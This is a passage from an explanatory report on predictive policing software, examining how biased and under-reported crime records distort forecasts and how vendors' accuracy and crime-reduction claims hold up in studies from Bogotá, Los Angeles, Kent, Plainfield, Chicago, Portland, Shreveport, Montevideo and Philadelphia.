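Akpinar and colleagues tested this at the scale of a city. Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents twice a year and asks whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 urban districts, and the share of those victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

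The researchers generated six years of artificial crime with a model from the same family as ETAS, so they knew where every crime had happened. They removed some crimes in each district to match its population and victimisation rate, then removed more to match its reporting rate. They trained one forecasting model on all the crimes left after the first step and another on only the reported ones. On each of 189 days, each model flagged the 50 squares with the highest forecasts, about 6% of the city. The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times.

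The model trained on all the crimes put roughly the right number of hot spots in every district. The model trained on reported crimes did not:

| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | Predicted hot spots compared with true ones | True crime rate a square needed to be flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 20.4% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | too few | 0.73 |
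| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | too many | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 126.1% | 0.27 |

The last column gives expected crimes per square per day, in a simulation that scaled the population down to a fortieth. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. Usaquén had the city's highest victimisation rate but lost four-fifths of its hot spots. A simple moving average produced similar errors, so changing the forecasting method would not have helped much.

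The neglected districts were not consistently poor. Usaquén, which got too few hot spots, is among Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while Kennedy, which got too many, is working and lower class. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's low reporting rate may partly reflect its larger share of residential burglary and theft, which victims may consider less serious. In a city where reporting follows income or race more closely, the prediction errors would also follow income or race more closely.

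One remedy is to divide each square's forecast by its district's reporting rate. In the simulation, this brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model often still picked the wrong squares. In the North and South example, a South square with three burglaries has a 34% chance that nobody reports any of them, and dividing zero by the reporting rate of 0.3 still gives zero. The correction therefore restores a district's total without showing where in the district the missing crimes were.

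The study's main limitation is that it used simulated crime, although this allowed the researchers to count unreported offences. They gave the forecasting model nearly the same structure as the model that generated the crimes, which removes most other sources of error. They also assumed that patrols had no effect on crime or reporting. Their squares were a kilometre wide, about 44 times the area of a typical prediction box, and missing reports would probably distort smaller boxes more. The exercise is fairly close to practice. Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos (2018) built a forecasting model of the same family for Bogotá and describe its deployment in *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling*.

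### When officers distort the records

Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, simulated what happens when biased officers downgrade or upgrade crimes. As Semsar and colleagues describe the study, he removed 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the crimes from a real dataset to imitate downgrading, and added the same percentages to imitate upgrading. Each time, he refitted the model and checked whether its parameters had moved more than one standard deviation from their original values. Upgrading had a noticeable effect once it reached 10%, while downgrading had to be substantial before it mattered.

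This is some reassurance about occasional misconduct, but it doesn't show that the map is right. Sergeants act on the ranking of boxes, and two boxes close to the cut-off can swap places even when the parameters barely change. The distortions Brantingham tested were also small compared with those in Bogotá. With the reporting rates there, the same amount of crime would produce 61% fewer records in Usaquén than in Antonio Nariño, the district where residents reported most. That is three times the largest loss Brantingham tested.

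Richardson and colleagues studied police forces where misconduct was frequent. They identified 13 US jurisdictions that used or developed predictive systems around the time government investigators or federal courts found corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. They then compared the dates of the misconduct with public information about each system's data. In nine jurisdictions, records from the period of misconduct were available to train or inform the software. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

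The strongest case in "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" is Chicago. The city's Strategic Subject List counted arrests, including drug arrests, even without convictions. It covered years when, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, many police stops were unlawful. Those years also overlapped with a federal investigation that found false or inaccurate officer reports. In New Orleans, city presentations show that a Palantir system used police reports and the cards officers fill in after questioning people. Federal investigators had already criticised the department's arrest data and its cards. The city ended the arrangement in 2018.

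The link is weaker in Maricopa County, Arizona, where a federal court found that the sheriff's office had made unconstitutional traffic stops of Latino drivers. The sheriff's office shared records with nearby cities through a regional platform. One of those cities, Mesa, bought PredPol, but Richardson and colleagues could not confirm that Mesa had passed the sheriff's records on to the company. Richardson and colleagues show that many systems could have used tainted records, but not how much those records changed any forecast.

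Maricopa also shows how unlawful policing can make records of reported crime less complete. The US Justice Department found that the sheriff's practices had created a "wall of distrust" that made victims and witnesses less willing to come forward. Removing arrest data from the model would not recover the missing reports.

Brantingham wants police to find and correct the biases in crime records instead of rejecting the data, but Richardson and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably separate good records from bad when the same department produced both. Correction is reasonable when an error has a known cause and can be checked against an independent source, as with a wrong address. It is much less convincing for burglaries that nobody reported or stops that officers invented.

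### Checks a city can run

A victim survey is the best way to check how often victims report crime, but national surveys rarely help a single city. The US survey covers about 95,000 households and publishes results only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas. A city that runs its own survey should ask where each crime happened, rather than grouping answers by where people live, as Bogotá's survey did. It also needs a large sample. If Bogotá's 10,000 respondents were spread evenly, each district had about 526, of whom perhaps 68 had been victims. A reporting rate of 28% estimated from 68 people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A sample that size is enough to find a district where hardly anyone reports crime, but too small for fine corrections to a forecast.

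Without a survey, an analyst can look for areas with unusual-looking records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting profile with those of areas that have similar crime records. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but does not prove that crimes are missing. For violence, hospital counts of assault injuries are a useful comparison, since badly hurt people need treatment whether or not they call the police.

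The vendor should list every crime type that goes into the model and every type left out. The crimes PredPol left out included rape, domestic violence and drug crimes, so an area ranked low on its map could still have a lot of domestic violence. For each type included, the analyst should work out what share of records came from officers rather than callers, which many dispatch systems log. If officers opened most of the records for a type, the department should treat it like drug offences and either leave it out or forecast it separately. The department should also leave out catch-all categories until someone has sorted their records into specific crime types.

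Address errors are the easiest to find. The analyst lists the 50 addresses with the most recorded crimes and looks up each one. A shopping centre may really have that many crimes, but a police station, a hospital, the city hall or the exact centre of the city is probably a default that staff or software filled in. The analyst should also count the records in each district that have no usable location, because the software may drop them without warning. The officer's written account often gives the true address. If it doesn't, leaving the record out is better than keeping it with a false address.

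Changes in recording rules show up as sudden jumps in the data. The analyst plots monthly counts for each crime type and police division over the whole training period, and asks the records staff about any lasting step up or down. A new database, an online reporting form or a stricter definition of assault can each cause one. A change that affects the whole city at once will do little to the ranking, but if one division adopts a new rule a year before the others, its streets will look safer or more dangerous even if crime hasn't changed. Calls for service help to separate changes in recording from changes in crime. If recorded assaults fall by a third in one division while calls about fights stay level, the fall probably comes from a rule change. The same timeline should mark any period that a court or investigator has criticised. A model that uses only the last 365 days will drop those records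 within a year of the misconduct ending, whereas one that uses ten years of data will keep using them for a decade.

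## Testing claims about accuracy

Once a city has checked its records, it can test how often the forecasts based on them come true. The result depends heavily on how the vendor or researcher counts. Without any arithmetic error, the same set of forecasts can be rated 98% accurate, twice as good as a trained analyst's, and wrong 99 times out of 100.

### One forecast, five headline numbers

Between May 2012 and January 2013, Mohler and colleagues had their ETAS model draw 20 boxes for each 12-hour shift in the Southwest division of Los Angeles. On 117 of those days, officers did not receive the model's boxes. The police recorded 986 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles in the division on those days, and 46 of them fell inside a box. The model drew about 4,680 boxes over those 234 shifts, and the 20 boxes for each shift covered 1.32% of the division's land.

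| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capture rate: the share of all recorded crimes that fell inside the boxes | 46 ÷ 986 | 4.7% |
| Box hit rate: the share of boxes in which a matching crime was recorded | 46 ÷ 4,680 | 1.0% |
| Prediction accuracy index (PAI): the capture rate divided by the share of the area that was flagged | 4.7 ÷ 1.32 | 3.5 |
| Improvement on the division's own analyst, who captured 2.1% | 4.7 ÷ 2.1 | 2.2 times |
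| Squares labelled correctly as "crime" or "no crime" | about 347,500 ÷ 353,100 | 98.4% |

The 98.4% accuracy figure is the most impressive number but also the least useful, because a forecast of no crime anywhere would have been more accurate. The division has about 1,500 squares and recorded about four of these crimes per shift, so that forecast would have been right for 99.7% of the squares.

A capture rate means little without the area flagged, because a department that flags the whole city captures every crime. The PAI corrects for this by dividing the capture rate by the share of the area flagged. Boxes placed at random score about 1 on average. A PAI of 3.5 means that crime was 3.5 times as dense inside the boxes as in the division overall.

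The box hit rate reflects what officers would experience, but with four crimes and 20 boxes per shift, even a perfect forecast would score only about 21%. The model's 1% means that about one box in 100 had a crime at some point in its 12 hours. An officer who visited each box once for 15 minutes would be there during a crime about once in 4,900 visits. The visits can therefore be worthwhile only if they deter crime, which an accuracy test does not measure.

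Precision is the equivalent of the box hit rate for person-based risk scores. It is the share of people flagged as high risk for whom the predicted event happened, and it also tends to be low when the event is rare.

### Later data, silent tests and baselines

A model can fit chance patterns in old records, so a fair test scores it only on crimes that happened after the period covered by its training data. Analysts usually do this with a backtest. They might train the model on data from 2022 to 2024, have it forecast each day of 2025, and compare the forecasts with the crimes police recorded.

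Backtests can still overstate a model's accuracy. If a burglary happened on Monday but the owners reported it on Friday, today's database lists it under Monday, even though a forecast made on Tuesday could not have used it. The analyst should give the model only the records that staff had entered by the morning of each forecast, which requires the date of entry as well as the date of the crime. Vendors can also try many settings on the test year and present the best one, which turns the test year into training data.

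If officers patrol a forecast box and nothing happens there, the forecast may have been wrong, or the patrol may have prevented the crime. A silent test avoids this problem by recording the software's forecasts without showing them to officers. In Southwest, the ETAS capture rate was 4.7% when officers did not have its boxes and 3.9% when they did. Deterrence would lower the rate in this way, but a gap of eight crimes could easily be chance.

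Patrols also continue during a silent test, and experienced officers will visit some of the flagged boxes anyway. A department can record these visits and check whether excluding the visited boxes changes the result.

The choice of baseline matters most because it determines what "better" means. Almost any map of past crime predicts better than randomly chosen areas, so outperforming a random baseline doesn't justify buying software.

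### The silent tests in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues ran silent tests in Southwest and in the Maidstone and Sevenoaks divisions of Kent Police in England. Each day the ETAS model and a crime analyst separately chose 20 boxes per shift. A crime counted only if it fell strictly inside a box.

In Kent, officers saw neither map between January and April 2013, so the researchers could score both on the same 58 days. In Southwest, officers received one of the two maps at random each day, and the researchers scored each map on the days when officers had the other one.

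The analyst in Kent spent three to four hours a day on 80 boxes and relied mainly on where prolific offenders lived and spent time. The analysts in Los Angeles spent one and a half to two hours and put boxes near clusters of recent crime. After the experiment, the researchers calculated how much crime simple counts from the previous three or seven days would have captured.

| | Southwest | Maidstone | Sevenoaks |
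|---|---|---|---|
| ETAS capture rate | 4.7% (46 of 986) | 9.8% (60 of 615) | 6.8% (39 of 576) |
| Analyst capture rate | 2.1% (20 of 933) | 6.8% (42 of 615) | 4.0% (23 of 576) |
| 7-day count map | 2.9% (27 of 933) | 6.2% (38 of 615) | 3.5% (20 of 576) |
| 3-day count map | 1.8% (17 of 933) | 2.9% (18 of 615) | 3.0% (17 of 576) |
| Random boxes, approximately | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of land flagged | 1.32% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
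| ETAS PAI | 3.5 | 85.2 | 55.7 |
| ETAS box hit rate | 1.0% | 2.6% | 1.7% |

ETAS captured between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as Maidstone's about three times in 100, and one as large as Southwest's about once in 1,000. The absolute gain was modest. In Southwest, the model captured 26 more crimes than the analyst over 117 days, or about one extra every four or five days, in a division that recorded more than eight crimes a day.

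The 7-day count maps performed about as well as the analysts in all three places, with no statistically detectable difference, and did slightly better in Southwest. These analysts were therefore a weak baseline, at least for the unusual task of placing 20 small squares per shift. Depending on the division, 8% to 19% of the analysts' boxes were in squares where no crime occurred during the experiment.

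The comparison most relevant to a buyer is with a count of crimes over the previous 365 days, the period the model learned from, but Mohler and colleagues did not make it. The model's boxes hardly changed from day to day, so much of its advantage over a 7-day count may come from using a full year of records, which can also be done in a spreadsheet. They cite earlier research on past data in which statistical models beat standard hot spot maps, including a long-term map of homicides. This evidence favours the model, but it comes from other places and other crimes. Including the 365-day count in the Southwest test would have taken little extra work and could have settled the question there.

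Five of the seven authors had a stake in the result. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and Short, Bertozzi and Tita sat on its board of advisors. The other two authors worked for the police forces in the trials. The authors disclosed the PredPol connections in the acknowledgements, and the design leaves less room for bias because both maps were final before the crimes took place. The stake matters more for the choices left to the authors, such as which baselines to include.

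### Why a PAI of 85 in Kent is not 24 times better than 3.5 in Los Angeles

Maidstone's PAI is about 24 times Southwest's, but the model captured only about twice the share of crime in Maidstone (9.8% against 4.7%). The rest of the gap comes from the difference in area. Maidstone covers 393 square kilometres and Southwest covers 34, so the same 20 boxes took up 0.11% of Maidstone and 1.32% of Southwest, a twelvefold difference.

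The crimes in the test are rare across much of a large rural division. If Los Angeles redrew the Southwest boundary to include an equal area of empty hillside, the PAI would double to 7.0 even though the predicted boxes stayed the same. The human analyst in Maidstone had a PAI of 59.6, 17 times the ETAS score in Southwest, but that gap is not a reason for Los Angeles to replace its software with a human analyst.

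The box hit rates differ less, at 2.6% in Maidstone and 1.0% in Southwest. They are not directly comparable either, because the Kent test also counted criminal damage. Mohler and colleagues warn that PAI varies with the size of the region, the mix of crimes and the length of the forecast, and recommend comparing methods within one region. A vendor's comparison of its PAI in one city with a competitor's in another should therefore not count as evidence that its product is more accurate.

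### Plainfield: right less than 1% of the time

In October 2023, The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* reported on Geolitica, formerly PredPol, in Plainfield, New Jersey. The journalists had found the company's predictions on an unsecured server and asked 38 police departments for records of when officers visited the predicted locations. Only Plainfield supplied enough records for an accuracy test.

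Plainfield's police said they had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols, so the data amounted to an unplanned silent test. Geolitica produced 23,760 predictions from 25 February to 18 December 2018, about 80 a day. The Markup removed the 129 predictions for boxes that an officer happened to visit, which left 23,631.

Each prediction specified a type of crime, a box of about 500 by 500 feet and a police shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. The Markup counted it as correct if the police recorded a crime of that type in that place during that shift. Because the markers were often off-centre, the journalists enlarged each box to 600 by 600 feet, which increased its area by 44% and favoured the company.

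Fewer than 100 of the software's predictions matched a recorded crime, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault (32 of 5,722 predictions) and 0.1% for burglary. The software predicted 34 of the 336 recorded crimes of the types it forecast, a capture rate of 10%.

Geolitica did not respond to the findings or to repeated requests for comment. SoundThinking, Geolitica's successor, told The Markup that it had not bought the source code for the prediction model.

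The Southwest test, which PredPol's founders presented as a success, had a box hit rate of only 1%, so the 0.6% is less damning than it sounds. The boxes were nearly the same size and the shifts nearly the same length. Southwest also had an easier rule, counting any of three types of crime as a hit.

The low rate in Plainfield was partly unavoidable. The city recorded about 1.1 crimes of the forecast types per day, and the software issued about 80 boxes. Even if it had put one box on each of the 336 crimes, the rate would have been only 1.4%. The more serious criticism is that 80 predictions a day is too many for about one crime. Niles, Illinois, which has about half Plainfield's population, averaged 231 a day.

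The Markup concluded that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" but did not calculate how often random predictions would have been correct. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so a 600-foot box takes up about 0.2% of it. As a rough estimate, if crimes were spread evenly over the city and the day, a random box would match a robbery or aggravated assault about 0.05% of the time and a burglary about 0.04% of the time.

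Geolitica's burglary forecasts were therefore about twice as accurate as random boxes, which fits The Markup's description. Its forecasts of robbery and assault were about 12 times as accurate. Some boxes overlapped, so one crime could make two predictions correct. If each crime is counted once, the software captured 14% of them, against about 2% for random boxes, still seven times as many. These ratios rest on only 20 violent crimes and eight burglaries, and a map of last year's robberies would also have easily beaten random boxes. Without a comparison with such a map, the Plainfield data cannot show whether the city got anything for its first-year fee of $20,500.

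Geolitica's website carried a testimonial from a Plainfield sergeant who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted location. A captain in the department said he didn't know of the incident. It could well have happened, since 20 robberies and assaults matched a predicted box. But with 80 boxes a day for months, a few striking coincidences are to be expected, so a buyer should also ask how many predictions missed.

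### The "90% accuracy" from Chicago

In June 2022, a University of Chicago team led by Ishanu Chattopadhyay published a model that learns how recorded crimes in one part of a city precede crimes in other parts. The claim of "about 90% accuracy" comes from the university's press release, *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance*. News coverage repeated it, including a report by Wray (2022) in a trade publication for city officials.

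The team divided Chicago into tiles about 1,000 feet (300 metres) across, each four times the area of a typical prediction box. It dropped tiles where fewer than 5% of days had a recorded crime, which left 2,205. For each remaining tile, the model estimated about a week ahead whether a violent crime, or a property crime, would occur on a given day. A forecast counted as correct if the crime occurred within a day of the predicted date.

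The 90% is the area under the curve (AUC), a measure of ranking, which the team calculated for each tile and then averaged. A tile's AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen day with a crime than to a randomly chosen day without one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. The average was close to 90% in Chicago and between 86% and 90% in the other cities the team tested.

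A model with an AUC of 90% can still be wrong in most of its warnings. When the team set the model to catch 80% of property crimes in Chicago, it correctly left unflagged only 68% of the tile-days without one. Property crimes occurred on about 7% of tile-days. In every 1,000 tile-days, the model would therefore flag 56 of the 70 that had a crime and about 298 of the 930 that did not, so about 16% of its warnings would be right. Allowing for the one-day margin would raise this estimate somewhat. The team's own figures for the share of warnings that were right, at the most favourable cut-off, were 43% for property crime and 46% for violent crime.

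The team also reported accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of forecasts that were correct, which was 93% for property crime. Forecasting no property crime in any tile on any day would also have scored 93%.

The team calculated the AUC within each tile, so it measures whether the model can distinguish higher-crime days from lower-crime days in the same place. It does not help a sergeant choose which place to send a spare car.

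The research is much more careful than the headline. The team tested the tool on later data, and Chattopadhyay warned that its accuracy did not mean police should use it to swarm neighbourhoods. He proposed using it to simulate how crime and enforcement affect each other. A vendor who cites this study as proof that crime forecasting is 90% accurate has misread it.

### The federal forecasting contest

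Contests avoid some of these problems because all contestants make forecasts for the same city from the same data and are scored the same way. The National Institute of Justice ran one in 2017, with prizes of up to $1.2 million. Contestants received five years of calls to the police in Portland, Oregon, and had until 28 February to submit maps of where calls would cluster from 1 March. They forecast burglary, vehicle theft, street crime and all calls combined, for periods from one week to three months. Nobody could tune a model to the outcomes, because the crimes had not yet happened.

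The institute received 62 entries and scored each forecast on two measures, PAI and PEI*. PEI* is the number of crimes a map captured divided by the most that any map could have captured with the same flagged area. A map that captured 30 crimes when the best possible map would have captured 40 has a PEI* of 0.75.

Flagging less land tends to raise a forecast's PAI. Suppose ten squares have three crimes each and the next ten have one each. A map of the first ten captures 30 crimes, or three per square. Adding the next ten raises the total to 40 but lowers the density to two per square, so the PAI falls by a third. Contestants who want a high PAI therefore have an incentive to flag as little land as possible, in the smallest squares allowed.

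The rules allowed cells of 62,500 to 360,000 square feet and a flagged area of 0.25 to 0.75 square miles, out of about 148. *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts* (Mohler and Porter, 2017) describes the approach taken by their team, PASDA. PASDA entered as a large business, and Mohler gave PredPol as one of his affiliations. The team used the smallest cells permitted, about a quarter of the size of a usual prediction box, and its scores imply that it flagged the minimum area every time. It then adjusted the shape, position and angle of the whole grid to get the highest PAI on past data.

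Rotating the grid alone raised the PAI for burglary by a third, from 13.6 to 18.1. Police would hardly notice the difference, because rotating the grid adds no information about burglars. Another team, which won eight categories, deliberately kept its model simple so that it could try as many grids as possible.

PASDA won nine of the 20 PAI categories in its division. Some of its scores show how little a high PAI can mean:

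| Forecast | Crimes captured | Capture rate | PAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary, one week | 1 of 20 | 5% | 29.5 |
| Burglary, three months | 8 of 268 | 3% | 17.6 |
| Vehicle theft, one week | 3 of 71 | 4% | 24.9 |
| Street crime, one week | 99 of 629 | 16% | 92.8 |
| All calls, one week | 392 of 3,876 | 10% | 59.5 |

The first row depends on a single burglary. If that burglary had happened just outside the forecast area, the PAI would have been zero, and a second hit would have raised it to 59. The National Institute of Justice's results page, *Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*, lists four students as tied on both measures in the one-week and two-week burglary forecasts. The street crime result is much more reliable because it is based on 99 hits, so chance affects it less.

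For street crime, Mohler and Porter's random forest (a set of decision trees that vote on the answer) relied most on incident counts from 6 to 14 months earlier and from more than 14 months earlier. Counts from the latest two months mattered less. The contest did not test forecasts for single shifts, though, where yesterday's crimes might matter more.

In *NIJ's Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*, a summary of the results for the Justice Department, Hunt (2018) reports that no algorithm did well across all crime types and periods. Maps with smaller cells and less flagged land scored higher on PAI but not on PEI*. Hunt advises departments to keep cell size constant when evaluating a strategy, because switching to smaller cells can look like an improvement.

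PEI* also has a weakness when the forecast covers one shift. If there are more boxes than crimes, a perfect map would capture every crime, so PEI* equals the capture rate. In Southwest, PEI* would have been 4.7%.

The Chicago team later ran its model on the Portland data and beat the best entry in 119 of 120 comparisons. The result is promising, but it is weaker evidence than a successful forecast made in advance, because the outcomes were already public when the team ran its model. The contestants had submitted their maps before any of the crimes took place.

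### Recent comparisons

The contest is now nine years old and remains unusual. Researchers still publish new models, but mostly at scales too coarse for patrols to use. *Hybrid ST-ResNet and LSTM approach for precise crime hotspot prediction*, for example, maps theft in Chicago in squares of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 metres. The smallest squares each cover the area of 11 prediction boxes, and the largest cover 178. The 2026 comparison by Semsar, Waters and colleagues uses simulation, which can show how methods behave under known conditions but not how a product performs in a particular city.

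There appears to be no public independent test comparing forecasts from SoundThinking's ResourceRouter, the main US product, with a map of one year's crime counts. This is the comparison a buyer most needs, so cities will have to run it themselves.

### What to ask for

A vendor who has tested its forecasts can supply these without much work:

- The raw counts: crimes recorded, crimes inside boxes, boxes issued, boxes with at least one crime, land flagged and total land. Anyone can work out the capture rate, box hit rate and PAI from these six numbers. A vendor that offers only a percentage has chosen which one to show.
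- The rule for a match, fixed before the test. It should cover the crime types, the box size, the time window and any margin for near misses. It should also specify what happens to a burglary that occurred at some point in a ten-hour range.
- Results for each crime type separately. In Plainfield, a combined score would have hidden the difference between violent crime, which the software forecast fairly well compared with chance, and burglary, which it did not.
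- The same test on a count of the previous 365 days, with the same number of boxes of the same size. The city's analyst should draw this map, and it should cover the same shifts.
- The names of the people who ran the test, and who paid them.

The city should keep its own dated copy of every forecast from the first day. The Markup could check Plainfield's forecasts only because someone had left them on an open server.

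Pittsburgh is a good model for testing before any purchase. Fitzpatrick and colleagues compared ten forecasting methods on five years of the city's crime records, imitating the weekly forecasts a police analyst would make. They looked at both how much crime each method captured and how widely it spread its hot spots, then used the results to design the field experiment.

A silent test should follow, and it has to run long enough to compare the maps reliably. If the vendor's map captures 6% of crimes and the count map 4%, a city needs about 1,900 recorded crimes to detect that gap reliably, or about 800 if the two maps mostly capture the same ones. That would take three to seven months at Southwest's rate and between two and four and a half years at Plainfield's.

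A town in that position can still run a backtest on several years of old records, but it should also ask whether it has enough crime to make forecasts for each shift. Police in Elgin, Illinois, a city about twice the size of Plainfield, complained to Geolitica that officers doubted its predictions. The company replied that the software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime".

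## Testing whether forecast-led patrols reduce crime

A forecast can reduce crime only if officers go somewhere they would not have gone anyway, stay long enough to be noticed, and deter offenders who don't then move around the corner or come back an hour later. Any of these steps can fail even when the forecast is right. A burglar inside a block of flats may never see the patrol car outside, and a seventh visit adds little in an area that officers already drive past six times a shift.

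Officers on short visits almost never catch an offender in the act, so the benefit has to come from deterrence, which leaves no record. The only way to measure it is to compare crime with an estimate of what crime would have been without the patrols.

### Before-and-after figures

In 2013 Atlanta's police gave PredPol to two of the city's six patrol zones for 90 days. Compared with the same period a year earlier, crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones and stayed level or rose in the other four. This is better than most vendor evidence because it includes areas without the software. But the police chose the two zones themselves, and the yearly change in crime often differs by several percentage points between parts of a city. A new commander, the arrest of one busy car thief or extra attention from headquarters during the pilot could each have produced the same figures.

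Most before-and-after claims have no comparison areas, so they can't separate the software's effect from a citywide trend. Burglary fell in most American cities during the 2010s, so a department that bought the software in those years could show a fall afterwards even if the software had no effect.

A more subtle problem is regression to the mean, in which an unusually high count tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a city has 1,000 squares that each average two burglaries a year. By chance alone, about 17 of them will have six or more in a given year. If the police flag those 17, their average will fall from 6.4 burglaries to about two the next year, a drop of more than two-thirds, even without any patrols. Real squares differ in their underlying risk, so the actual drop is smaller, but crime still tends to fall in places chosen because they have just had a lot of it. The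 pilots of the England and Wales crime map, which have a 30% target, will have the same problem if they start where knife crime has recently peaked.

Crime figures for the flagged boxes alone also leave out displaced crime. If a patrol only shifts a theft two streets away, the box looks safer but the city has just as much crime.

### The Los Angeles trial

The best-known claim that forecasting software reduces crime comes from Mohler and colleagues, several of whom had a stake in PredPol. Their field trial covered 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions: 124 in Foothill, 152 in North Hollywood and 234 in Southwest. Each day a random number generator decided whether officers got the map from the ETAS forecasting model or the crime analyst's. The two maps looked alike, and neither officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers were told to "get in the box" when they had time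 and to choose their own tactics there.

This is a strong design for comparing two maps, because the same officers worked the same streets under both. The headline result, a 7.4% reduction in crime, comes from a different comparison, in which Mohler and colleagues examined how daily crime in a division varied with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On days with the ETAS map, each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. Officers averaged about 620 minutes a day, or 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58. On days with the analyst's map, the association was about half as strong and could easily have been zero.

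Officers patrolled the boxes when they were free from other duties, so patrol time was not randomised and was higher on quiet days. On a day with 15 burglaries and car thefts, they were busy taking reports. Days with a lot of crime would therefore have little patrol time in the boxes even if the patrols deterred nobody. Comparing the two maps does not support the result either, because the difference between their slopes (0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes) is smaller than its standard error (0.67).

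The random choice of map does allow a fair comparison, using the totals that Mohler and colleagues published:

| Division | Days with each map (ETAS, analyst) | Crimes per day, ETAS map | Crimes per day, analyst map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62, 62 | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 70, 82 | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 117, 117 | 8.38 | 8.43 |

Across the three divisions, crime was about 1% lower on ETAS days. Given the number of crimes, the true difference could be anywhere from 7% lower to 5% higher, so the trial is compatible with the software having a modest advantage or none. It can't show how much either kind of patrol achieved compared with no directed patrol, because every day had one or the other.

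### What must have happened outside the boxes

The 7.4% also has to fit the amount of crime the boxes contained. In Southwest's silent test, the ETAS boxes captured 46 of 986 crimes in 117 days. On the 117 days when officers did have the ETAS map, 38 crimes fell inside the boxes. In weekly terms:

| Southwest division | Crimes per week |
|---|---|
| Whole division, officers without the ETAS map | 59.0 |
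| Inside the ETAS boxes, officers without the map | 2.8 |
| Inside the ETAS boxes, officers with the map | 2.3 |
| Fall inside the boxes | 0.5 |
| Fall that the 7.4% estimate implies for the division | 4.3 |

Stopping every crime in every box would have reduced the division's total by 2.8 crimes a week, but the estimate implies a reduction of 4.3. The boxes account for only about 0.5 of that reduction, so the other 3.8 or so must have come from places that officers were not told to patrol.

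Some benefit outside the boxes is plausible, since officers drive through the surrounding streets to reach a box, and an offender who sees a patrol car may stay home for a few hours. But the effect would have to be large. The eight squares around each of the 20 boxes together cover about 11% of the division. If crime there was twice as dense as in the division overall, these squares would have had about 12.5 crimes a week, and the patrols would have had to prevent 30% of them. Crime fell by 17% inside the boxes, where the officers were patrolling, and it is hard to see why patrols would work better in the surrounding squares.

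The effect of spare time on the estimate is a simpler explanation, though a smaller real reduction may be hidden in the data. Mohler and colleagues' projection that the software would save Los Angeles $17.3 million a year has the same weakness, because it multiplies the 4.3-crime estimate by 21 divisions.

Official summaries have made the result look firmer. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's site that rates crime programmes, calls the Los Angeles programme "Promising" based on this one trial. It describes the 7.4% as a reduction per 1,000 minutes of patrol compared with patrols based on the analysts' maps. In the paper, the figure is the reduction at average patrol levels, about 620 minutes a day, compared with no patrol in the boxes. A councillor relying on the site would think the software had outperformed the analysts by 7.4%. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works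 in American Policing, Part 6*, the police department's inspector general concluded that there was too little data to show that PredPol had reduced crime.

### Shreveport and Montevideo

A 2012 trial in Shreveport compared forecasting with an approach most departments already have, sending officers to clusters of recent crime. The police took the six districts with the most property crime and randomly chose three to use a model that predicted, block by block, where property crime would occur. The other three kept the existing approach. Both groups received overtime money for special operations. RAND's evaluators found no significant difference in property crime between the groups, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018).

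In this trial, two of the three forecasting districts, both under the same commander, averaged 35% less property crime during the first four months, a result that vendors might quote. Effort in those two districts then declined over the last three months, and crime rose back to the level of the comparison districts. The third forecasting district had the same kind of map and saw no significant change.

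This pattern suggests that what officers did mattered more than the map. The two successful districts shared a commander, so they are closer to one case than two, and the 35% figure covers only the districts and months that did best. The forecasting districts also skipped the joint meetings meant to coordinate their tactics. The evaluators listed several possible reasons for the overall result, including poor implementation, too little data, and forecasts that added too little to an ordinary hot spot map to change what officers did.

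A trial in six districts could not have settled whether forecast-led patrols reduce crime. There are 20 ways to pick three districts out of six, so even if the three forecasting districts had the three largest falls in crime, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

A randomised trial with more units, in Montevideo, Uruguay, reached a similar result. Half of the police precincts got forecasting software developed in the United States, and the other half kept their local crime analysts. Crime did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the analysts were more cost-effective. In a second experiment, specially trained officers were randomly assigned to patrol areas and shifts. They spent 20% more time at their assigned places, and robberies fell by 30% during the high-crime shifts, though not at other times. Together, the experiments suggest that getting officers to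 patrol their assigned places mattered more than how those places were chosen.

### Philadelphia's marked cars

Ratcliffe and colleagues tested what officers should do with a forecast. Philadelphia has 22 police districts. They excluded the airport and the district with the least crime, grouped the rest by crime and demographics, and randomly gave each of the 20 one of four conditions:

- **Control:** officers had no access to the software.
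- **Awareness:** supervisors pointed out the day's three HunchLab boxes at roll call and asked officers to pay attention to them when they could.
- **Marked car:** as above, plus a marked car, usually with two officers, that patrolled only the three boxes for the whole shift.
- **Unmarked car:** as above, but with an unmarked car and often plain-clothes officers.

The property crime phase ran for three months in the summer of 2015, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. each day. After a new random draw, a violent crime phase ran for three months over the winter, from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m.

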